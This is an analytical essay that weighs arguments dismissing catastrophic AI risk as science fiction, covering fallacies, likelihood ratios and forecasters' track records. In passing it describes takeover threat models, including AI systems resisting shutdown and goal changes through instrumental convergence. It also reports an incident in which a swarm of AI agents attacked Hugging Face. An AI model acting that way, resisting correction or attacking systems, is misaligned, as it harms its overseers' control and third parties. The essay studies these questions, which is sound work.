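# Arguments that dismiss catastrophic AI risk as science fiction, and how well they hold up

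## The claim being dismissed and how to test a dismissal

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. The worry predates current AI. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described a machine that could repeatedly improve its own intelligence. The worry reached a wide audience in 2023, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Many people reject the worry without disputing the reasoning behind it. They object that it sounds like a film, that people managed earlier technologies, or that laws and institutions would prevent the worst.

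US President Donald Trump rejected the claim on 14 September 2026, in six posts on his Truth Social network. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, named himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Two days earlier Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had echoed his call. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over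 the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

The posts mix at least six arguments. The marching robots make the fear look silly. Trump also used guilt by association, grouping the AI warnings with global warming, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. He attacked the motives of AI's critics, writing that "they're working for people" without America's interests at heart (Raw Story, *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse*, 2026). He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. And he argued that only China is happy when Americans turn against AI.

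The guardrail argument is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because a president doesn't need to protect people from a danger that does not exist. It is closer to Trump's position in July, after the OpenAI incident, when *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted him as saying "We're looking at controls". His change of mind within seven weeks suggests that the six arguments need separate treatment, though it is not evidence about AI either way. Someone could accept the argument about China, for example, and still think the danger is real.

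### The basic case

Whether any of these arguments succeeds depends on what exactly the worried people claim. The basic case for catastrophic AI risk has four steps:

1. People build AI that outperforms humans at most tasks that confer power, such as research, persuasion, hacking and planning.
2. Some of that AI acts toward ends people did not intend, or serves people who mean harm.
3. Nobody stops it in time.
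4. The result is a catastrophe.

The basic case doesn't involve robots or hatred of humanity. Other writers break the argument down differently. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version in which humans build AI systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to achieve them, so that AI ends up controlling the future. That version leaves out malicious people, whereas step 2 of the basic case can happen with or without them.

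*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes. In the misuse route, which the paper groups with accidents, AI gives expert knowledge to people who want to kill. For example, researchers showed in 2022 that they could easily use an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Similar methods might yield worse pathogens, and cheap gene synthesis increases the number of people who could make them. This route does not require an AI with goals of its own, or even one that is generally smarter than people.

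The other route starts from the difficulty of saying precisely what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A capable system with a badly specified goal would be merely a nuisance if people could always correct it, so the worried side also relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system whose task is to cure a disease, win lawsuits or raise a shop's sales cannot do it after being switched off, and could do it better with more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to stay in operation, gain resources, become more capable and keep its goals from being changed, whatever those goals are. The thesis applies to systems that plan toward a goal, and whether the systems companies actually train plan in this way is an empirical question.

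Neither route has to look like a coup. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intended the deaths: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt takeover with slowly accumulating damage to economic and political structures, which weakens a society until a further shock makes it collapse permanently. Ridiculing the idea of marching robots does not address the second scenario.

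Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and they limited their own paper to extinction. Catastrophic AI risk is broader, because it includes the possibility that people permanently lose control of their affairs. A critic who showed that AI could never kill everyone would refute the extinction claim but would not rule out that loss of control.

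### How to take an argument apart

People seldom state their arguments in full. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used an ensemble of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that speakers had reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument contained at least one premise that the speaker had left unsaid. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, but these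 findings are a good reason to write down an argument's premises before judging it, because a listener who checks only the stated facts may find little wrong with either man's argument.

Once the premises are written down, the first step is to check whether the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "Every bus on this route stops at the station, and this bus is on the route, so it stops at the station" is valid. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. If the bus company dropped the station from the route last week, the argument is still valid but no longer sound.

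*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines a valid argument for doom with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject one premise or the other, so the paper classifies the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. Most arguments about the future only make a conclusion more or less likely, and a good objection can work in the same way. An objection that gives solid grounds for thinking step 2 half as likely is useful even if it doesn't disprove that step.

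Trump's question about industry leaders falls well short of that standard. Even if no industry ever sincerely asks for ruinous regulation, and AI companies are now asking for it, this would show at most that their leaders are insincere, and the danger could still be real.

Someone who concludes that the danger is unreal because of the motives of those who describe it commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. A dentist who earns money from fillings has a motive to find cavities, which is a reason to get a second opinion, but the tooth may still be rotten. The claim that the alarm is manufactured, which is popular among Trump's allies, rests on the same fallacy. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". The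 risk could be real even if he is right about the funding.

Origins do matter when the only thing on offer is somebody's word. The tool for that is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A colleague who comes in with a dripping umbrella is far more likely on a wet day than on a dry one, so the umbrella should nearly settle the question of rain. A colleague in a winter coat in January is about as likely either way, and the coat should settle nothing. The arithmetic is short when one writes beliefs as odds:

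odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A reader who puts the chance of a serious danger at 10% gives it odds of 1 to 9. If heads of AI companies would be twice as likely to call for costly rules when the danger is real as when it is not, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the chance rises to about 18%. (These figures are invented to illustrate the method.) Trump's premise that business leaders almost never ask for rules that would hurt them raises the ratio, because something unusual must then have made these ones ask, possibly fear. A sceptic can lower the ratio back toward 1 by showing that large firms gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. That would be a reasonable argument for giving the warnings less weight as evidence, but it would not show that there is no danger.

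The comparison with global warming and the impeachments raises the problem of the reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. A couple asking their neighbours how long a kitchen renovation will take will get one answer from people with new houses and another from people with old wiring. People who disagree about an estimate are often disagreeing only about which class to use. Trump's class consists of claims that he had already judged false, so placing AI in it assumes that the warnings about AI are false too. A fairer version would count how many past warnings from the same people came true, but the people warning about AI are not the same people who made the earlier claims. In the summer of 2026 they included more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, who signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", according to Semafor's *Trump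 eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026). The scientific evidence also supports at least one of the warnings in Trump's class, the one on climate.

### A smaller risk and a negligible one

People who object to the basic case may conclude that the risk is smaller than the case's advocates say, or that people can stop thinking about it. An argument offered for the second conclusion is a dismissal. Speakers easily slide from one conclusion to the other because both sound like disagreement with the pessimists.

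The difference shows up in what each has to prove. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the share of the risk that some precaution would remove at a cost of *C*. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

and so a person may skip it only when *p* is below *C* / (*r* × *L*). The larger the loss, the lower that threshold. Householders follow the same logic when they insure against fire, although very few expect one this year.

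Suppose a critic shows that the chance of AI killing everyone is 0.1% and not 10%. That hundredfold reduction would make some drastic policies look foolish. But with about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone still means eight million expected deaths, and a precaution that removed a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation. To justify ignoring the risk, the critic would have to show that the probability is several more orders of magnitude lower, or that no affordable precaution would help.

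Such low estimates are hard to justify, because the argument for them might be mistaken. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in a proof that the risk is one in a million, but thinks the risk would be 5% if the proof were wrong. The reader's overall estimate should then be about 1% of 5%, or one in 2,000. That is 500 times the proof's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the proof is wrong. A dismissal therefore has to be nearly certain as well as correct, whereas an objection meant only to lower the estimate can succeed even if readers have a fair amount of doubt about it.

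Critics of this reasoning are right that large stakes alone do not justify attention. Anyone can invent a disaster and attach an enormous loss to it, so if large stakes were enough, we could never dismiss any invented disaster. Philosophers disagree about how small a probability must be before one may treat it as zero. People who worry about AI risk need to give reasons for *p*, step by step, however large *L* is.

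Precautions also have costs, and Trump's argument that slowing down may let China take the lead is about those costs (*C*). It deserves an answer as a point about policy, though one claim supporting it was poorly backed. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Trump claimed President Xi Jinping had just promised to put nothing in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had said so. The day before, RTL Today reported, China's minister of state security had published a warning that AI endangered the country's national security. Even a well-supported version of the argument would not change *p*, because a race can be worth running and still be dangerous.

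### Earlier catalogues of objections

Several writers have collected these objections. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about 35 in six categories. Objections about priorities hold that the danger is too distant or that something else matters more. Technical objections include the claims that superintelligence (an intellect far beyond a human's in nearly every field) is impossible and that people could always turn a machine off. Objections in a third category hold that safety research is futile or premature. Ethical objections include the view that smarter beings deserve to win. The objections Yampolskiy labels "biased" include the complaint that safety work slows research down, and the "miscellaneous" ones include the hope that regulation will prevent problems.

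Yampolskiy's list is still a useful record of the objections people make. One entry is that AI has no body and so cannot hurt anyone. Five years later, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still has a section answering "AI Has No Body", along with one on "AI Extinction Scenarios Are Science Fiction". The list is weaker as an assessment of those objections. Yampolskiy explains scepticism by the sceptics' salaries, self-esteem and lack of the right training, and compares it to climate change denial. This is the genetic fallacy, which is as much a mistake when used against optimists as when used against people worried about AI risk. He also argues that outright denial is scientifically unsound because someone could deliberately build a malevolent AI. That is one way step 2 could happen, but steps 3 and 4 would still need to be argued for.

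*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is a longer survey that sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Its headings include an illusion about time, an illusion about impossibility, and the inference that if we are unsure about something we need not worry. Sorting objections this way assumes that each one is mistaken, which a neutral survey would have to show case by case. The survey opens with a more useful distinction between denialists, who reject the idea of danger, and sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. This is close to the distinction between dismissing the risk and lowering the estimate.

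Swoboda and colleagues noticed that criticism of the existential-risk view was common in newspapers, blogs and interviews but scarce in academic journals, so it hadn't had the usual scholarly scrutiny. They chose three popular arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that human failings are the real problem, and that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it could intervene. They wrote out each argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, then asked whether the conclusion followed and whether the premises were true. They found none of the three a compelling reason to set the risk aside. They acknowledge that the premises are their own reconstruction, and a critic might not recognise every one. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. That affiliation is a reason to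 check the work, but it doesn't justify rejecting it.

### Which step each dismissal attacks

Numbering the steps lets us identify which of them, if any, an objection would refute. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who roughly divides the objections he hears from technical audiences into three kinds: denial that there is a problem, deflection to something more important, and an instant fix. Denial has to refute at least one of the four steps. An instant fix is a claim about step 2 or step 3, while a deflection can be correct even if all four steps are true.

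| Dismissal | Step it attacks | What it would have to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is a science fiction story | None | That resembling fiction makes a prediction less likely to be true |
| Too many things would have to go wrong | All four together | That the combined probability is tiny, with no other path to the same end |
| Such machines are impossible or far off | 1 | That nobody will build them, or that preparation can wait |
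| Machines have no wants, and only people are dangerous | 2 | That unintended goals cannot arise, and that people will not misuse AI catastrophically |
| People managed earlier technologies | 3, sometimes 4 | That AI belongs in the same reference class |
| People would notice and switch it off | 3 | That they would notice in time, be able to act, and agree to |
| Companies, courts and governments will hold developers to account | 2 and 3 | That the pressure works before the harm and not only after it |
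| It is hype, or a distraction | None | That motives or side effects bear on whether the danger is real |
| Many experts are not worried | None directly | That their opinion is good evidence about one or more steps |

Some entries in the table need qualification. "Far off" accepts that step 1 will happen and disputes only the date, so at best it justifies delay. The argument that only people are dangerous rules out one route through step 2 but draws attention to the other. An appeal to experts can be reasonable, since most people have to rely on somebody's judgement, but its strength depends on what those experts know about the step in question.

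A dismissal can contain truths without giving any reason to doubt a step in the argument. AI companies may profit from frightening talk, films may have shaped how people picture an AI takeover, and newspapers may neglect present harms in favour of future ones. All of this could be true even if people build the machines, some of them go wrong, and nobody stops them in time.

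## The argument that it is a science fiction story

People who compare AI risk to science fiction mean different things. Some, like Trump when he talked about marching robots, mean that the idea sounds like a film and is therefore false. Others argue more carefully that stories spread vivid ideas whether or not the ideas are good, so anyone who knows an idea mainly from stories should discount it. Still others argue that people who forecast the way novelists do have usually been wrong. The first argument, from origin, is a fallacy. The other two, from selection and from track records, carry some weight, though it is less clear how much.

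### Where the idea came from

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, the AI researcher Walid Saba calls talk of an existential threat from AI "science fiction, and bad science fiction for that matter". Aunt Edna is Saba's name for an ordinary person with common sense. She panics when a device on her daughter's coffee table answers a question about the weather, and calms down once she realises how simple it is. Saba advises her to treat news about the dangers of AI like a funny sitcom and sleep well.

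If Saba had stopped there, this would be a plain case of the genetic fallacy, but the essay also contains an argument. Saba reasons that a system can be dangerous in its own right only if it pursues a harmful goal through a plan, and a plan has subgoals. The system has to know that it has achieved one subgoal before moving on to the next, so it must be able to tell what is true. According to Saba, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot do this, so they cannot carry out a harmful plan.

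That argument attacks steps 1 and 2 of the basic case. Saba concludes that the risk is science fiction from premises about planning and truth, so the argument's strength doesn't depend on whether the risk resembles a story. Those premises are about language models of the GPT-4 period, so they can't show that later systems will have the same limits. Saba also sets misuse aside at the start, on the grounds that people misuse rocks and knives too, so the argument doesn't address one of the two routes through step 2.

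Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher, makes a more scholarly case in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He allows that stories about AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but denies that they offer valid foresight, because they are dramas written for a popular audience. He complains that the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry, is full of science fiction tropes. Grba is right that a film is not evidence about what machines will do, but the basic case doesn't use films as evidence. He also complains that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come about. That objection is more damaging, but it is an objection to step 1 and has nothing to do with tropes.

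The argument from origin would also count against harms that nobody disputes, because they appeared in fiction too. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a forum post, gives examples from several old stories. In Damon Knight's "Thing of Beauty" (1958), a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition under a nephew's name and wins. In 2022, an image that someone had made with the program Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair, and the judges had not realised that a machine made it. In a 1953 comic, robots discriminate against each other by the colour of their casing, and in a 1958 story, officials arrest a man for a crime that a computer predicts he will commit. Critics of AI risk often say that present harms such as biased software and predictive policing deserve the attention instead.

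A commenter on that post objected that hardly anyone who says "that's science fiction" reasons so badly. The commenter suggested that they usually mean that there is no clear sign of the danger, that no obvious path leads to it through well-understood phenomena, and that it depends on other things that exist only in stories, such as advanced nanotechnology or "backdoors" into the human mind. On this reading, anyone who finds the threat imminent has probably mistaken stories for a guide to reality.

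This is a much better argument, because it concerns the evidence. It also counts heavily against some scenarios. One in which an AI wins by releasing self-replicating nanomachines, for example, is only as credible as the nanomachines. But whether the argument holds depends on the version of the risk and on the current state of the world. The misuse route needs only dangerous knowledge and people willing to use it. And the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was real, though very far from a takeover.

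### Which ideas reach people

Another forum post, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), states the selection argument carefully. According to the post, most people who reject the risk say only that it is ridiculous or "sci-fi". The post tries to find the reasoning behind this gut feeling and identifies several arguments. One is that human prosperity has grown for 12,000 years despite every disaster. Another is that clever theories often fail in ways their inventors did not expect. A third is that the people who give the warnings gain status and donations if others believe them. The argument about fiction is separate from these.

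It starts from the concession that science fiction is a fairly good guide to future technology. Suppose Bob, a sceptic, hears many ideas about the future. Good ideas can reach him through colleagues, textbooks or the news, whether or not a novelist has used them, but he will probably never hear of a bad idea unless it makes a good story. So among the ideas Bob has heard, the ones from fiction will include an unusually large share of bad ones. This can happen even if novelists are no worse than anyone else at choosing ideas.

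Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about future dangers, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong, and half of each group appears in fiction. Bob hears about the right ideas because there is evidence for them, so he hears 40 of the 50 that appear in fiction and 40 of the 50 that don't. He hears 90 of the 450 wrong ideas that appear in fiction, through films and novels, but only 10 of the 450 that don't. Bob then knows 130 ideas that appear in fiction, of which 40 (31%) are right, and 50 that don't, of which 40 (80%) are right. He would be sensible to trust the ideas that appear in fiction less. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

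One commenter replied that the size of the discount should depend on how often ideas in fiction have come true. If writers pick ideas because they look cool, and that is unrelated to whether they come true, then an idea's appearance in fiction should not change anyone's mind about it. This is correct for the full set of 1,000 ideas, where half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones appear in fiction, but not for the 180 that Bob has heard of, which are the only ones he can have an opinion about.

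Another commenter had a better reply: the technical arguments should mostly "screen off" rules of thumb like this one. A used-car dealer's bad reputation matters to a buyer who knows nothing about the car, but it matters much less once a mechanic has taken the engine apart. Similarly, the association with fiction can help people decide whether to read about AI risk, but once they have read the arguments, they should judge it mainly by those. They should still keep some of their initial doubt, because readers can miss a flaw. Someone else in the discussion brought up the Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse, which probably seemed strong to people at the time.

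The argument's strength also depends on how a person heard about AI takeover. Someone who knows about it only from *The Terminator* is in Bob's position, but someone who heard about it because Geoffrey Hinton left Google is not, since that news would have reached them without any films. A sceptic could answer that the researchers watched films too. Grba notes that science fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that it can give certain concepts undeserved credibility. This moves the selection effect from the public to the researchers, and it is a good reason to examine closely the concepts that researchers take for granted.

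The post's author called the arguments, taken together, extremely strong, but still judged the arguments for the risk to be at least as strong. In the discussion, the author thought that the model of AI progress held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist, implied a risk of about 99%, and lowered this to about 60% to allow for the ways theories fail. These figures are guesses, but they show that a person can take the "ridiculous" argument very seriously, and even admire it, without coming close to dismissing the risk.

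### The size of the discount

The likelihood ratio gives a way to calculate what the association with fiction is worth. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before thinking about films, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of the dangers that turn out to be real appear in fiction first, and that 80% of the false ones do. The likelihood ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, and so

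odds after the evidence = 1/9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.083

which is a probability of about 7.7%. The reader should be a little less worried than before.

To dismiss the risk, the reader would need to reach a much lower probability, such as 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Getting there from odds of 1 to 9 requires a ratio of (1/999) ÷ (1/9), or about 0.009. For a danger's appearance in fiction to be such strong evidence against it, fewer than one in a hundred real dangers could have appeared in fiction first, even if every false one had.

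| Real dangers that appear in fiction first | False dangers that appear in fiction first | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.9% | 100% | 0.009 | 0.1% |

The middle row is based on the ideas that reached Bob. Half of the right ones and 90 of the 100 wrong ones came from fiction.

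All these percentages are illustrative. To get real ones, someone would have to list past warnings, true and false, without knowing which had appeared in novels, and then check which had. But the general result doesn't depend much on the starting point. A reader who began at 1% would drop to about 0.75% on the same assumptions. Readers could also count the discount twice. Most adults had seen killer robots on a screen long before they thought about AI policy, so someone who still arrives at 10% may already have applied it.

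### The record of novelists and futurists

A sceptic can argue from forecasters' track record instead of from where their ideas come from. If people who speculate about the distant future are nearly always wrong, warnings about AI deserve little trust, however reasonable they sound. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky responded to a similar challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction and warned against picking only those famous for being right. Karnofsky had a reason to hope for a favourable result, because he was defending the view that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history and was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

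At Karnofsky's request, the consultancy Arb Research collected predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb went through 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. The counts below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

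| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov and Clarke were right nearly half the time, and Heinlein about a third of the time. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov got 10 of the 21 hardest right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov foresaw that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke imagined huge factories using thermonuclear power to extract metals from the sea.

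Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, got far worse results from a different group. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to grade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku 3%, and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, made predictions that were mostly too vague to grade.

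Part of the gap comes from who was graded. Kurzweil and Kaku made their names with sweeping visions of the future, and both relied on exponential trends that did not continue. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The rest of the gap comes from how strictly the predictions were graded. Luu graded each one exactly as written, counted near misses as misses, and excluded statements that something "may" happen, whereas Arb marked some statements of that kind as right. Luu found that stricter grading of Arb's data would lower the scores substantially, but all three novelists would still score well above the futurists he had graded.

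A percentage for a forecaster's accuracy means little without the rules used to mark the predictions. An article by Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis claimed that Kurzweil's accuracy was 86%, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu used the same list and got 7%. Judges differ even when they share a set of rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had an AI model mark predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles on Arb's scale, and the model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

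Professionals did no better than Asimov and Clarke. In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest-rated was human hibernation lasting months or years. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list. If they meant that so many would come true, they were badly overconfident. That may matter more for AI than their hit rate, because a forecaster who is right 45% of the time is still useful to anyone who knows that figure.

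None of these scores covers fiction, since Arb deliberately left out novels and stories, and Luu's futurists wrote non-fiction. It isn't clear what a score for fiction would mean, because a novelist can describe a robot uprising without thinking one is likely. Asimov said he had no gift for prediction, according to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*. He liked to recall that his story in which nobody would ever climb Everest came out after Hillary and Tenzing had reached the top.

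What the scores do test is the claim that long-range speculation is worthless, and they don't support it. Nor do they give a probability for any particular forecast. Kurzweil's few hits tended to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, so his bold predictions did even worse than 7%. A critic could fairly put an AI catastrophe among the bold predictions and start from a low figure. But a low figure from this record would be a few per cent. Kaku's 3%, the lowest score among the futurists with enough clear predictions to grade, is still thirty times the 0.1% that a dismissal would have to get below. (Luu found no hits at all for a few others, but they had made too few checkable predictions to give a reliable rate.)

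Luu's more useful finding is that the good forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists had a few big ideas and what he calls a cocktail-party understanding of the rest. The good forecasters included the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and the Microsoft executives whose memos in the 1990s described how the internet would develop. Luu chose them from memory, and warns that this could bias the comparison. Gloomy futurists seemed no better than cheerful ones. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when they did not, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

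The best form of the track-record argument is therefore about whether the people who warn about AI know the subject or only have a big idea. Karnofsky says that current AI forecasts draw on surveys of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and training in how to state probabilities, whereas the Big Three mostly made casual guesses. Luu answers that a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it, and that a central report on when transformative AI will arrive depends heavily on a guess about the future price of computing by someone who was not an expert on chips. This is a reasonable criticism of a forecast about dates, but it has much less bearing on whether such systems would be dangerous once built.

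### Atomic bombs, asteroids and flying cars

The best-known case of fiction coming true is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which described cities destroyed by atomic bombs. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs keep exploding for days and his war takes place in 1956. The physicist Leo Szilard had read the book before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could happen, and in many accounts it played a large part in his work. The Nuclear Museum credits the novel with triggering his fascination with atomic energy.

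Szilard remembered it differently. In his recollections, *England 1933* (1967), he says that he read Wells in Berlin in 1932, that the book made a great impression, and that he regarded it as fiction. It did not start him wondering whether such things could happen. What did was a newspaper report in September 1933 of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who had dismissed the large-scale release of atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard was thinking this over in London when, as he tells it, he stopped at a red light. As he crossed the street it occurred to him that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. (Historians dispute some details of the scene, as Nuclear Secrecy notes.)

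Other physicists were unimpressed. Patrick Blackett told Szilard, "you will have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and then assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explains that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. When he heard in January 1939 that Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom, his reaction, according to *America 1938 through November 1940*, was "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He next thought of doing an experiment to find out whether fission released neutrons.

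Szilard's use of the novel is hard to fault. He relied on physics, not the novel, to judge whether a bomb was possible. Once the physics seemed to work, he used the novel to imagine what would follow, and took a precaution.

Early work on asteroids met with more general ridicule. Scientists who began studying the danger of an impact in the 1970s had little money, and Congress giggled at them, according to Time. The reaction was so common that it became known as the "giggle factor". A 1994 paper co-written by Lori Garver, later NASA's deputy administrator, and reprinted in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks* warned that anyone asking governments for money would have to overcome it. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's near-Earth-object programme, recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people used to laugh and ask when the last impact had been. Yet in 1908 an object had exploded over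 Siberia and flattened an area of forest larger than Los Angeles and Chicago combined.

The laughter about asteroid risk faded after 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and one of them produced a fireball five miles wide. According to Newsweek's *Planning Planetary Defense Against Asteroids* (2014), this was the first major impact that people had observed, and alarmed legislators responded by funding Spaceguard, a programme to predict similar disasters on Earth. The Jupiter impacts did not change the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth, so the earlier laughter had reflected people's attitudes rather than the size of the risk. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because astronomers had craters and a mass extinction as evidence and could estimate how often objects of a given size arrive. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so people who worry about one have to rely much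 more on argument.

Many other inventions have stayed in fiction. Nobody has built a faster-than-light spaceship, a teleporter or an antigravity machine. People did try to make jetpacks and flying cars part of ordinary life, but as one commenter on the "ridiculous" argument observed, they were too impractical to catch on. Faster-than-light travel conflicts with well-tested physics, while flying cars have been held back mainly by cost, noise and safety problems. The atomic bomb needed an element that releases enough neutrons, and uranium does. In each case, the outcome depended on facts about the world that people could investigate without consulting fiction.

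Wells's bomb is a counterexample to the claim that whatever appears in fiction is false, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It doesn't weaken the selection argument, which is consistent with some ideas from fiction being good. People remember Wells because he was right, and an advocate who cites only Wells and the asteroids is cherry-picking as much as a sceptic who cites only teleporters.

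Fiction can also affect what happens. Engineers sometimes build things because they read about them as children, and an AI model trained on human writing might imitate the AIs in it. Either effect would make an idea from fiction somewhat more likely to come true, which would push the likelihood ratio back up.

### Fear that comes from films

Fearing AI because of *The Terminator* and dismissing the risk because of it are the same mistake, since both treat a film as evidence about machines. People judge dangers partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and The Dish suggests that this leads them to underestimate disasters that have not happened lately. A film can make them overestimate a danger by supplying a vivid example of something that has never happened. It may also direct their fear at the wrong thing, such as metal soldiers with red eyes, which the basic case for AI risk does not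 require.

Studies give mixed evidence on whether films make people afraid of technology. Three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, so fiction can change political attitudes. The experiments found no loss of political trust, although many people assume that such stories cause one. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. This correlation may exist because people who like the idea choose to watch such films, but it doesn't suggest that science fiction has taught its viewers to fear machines.

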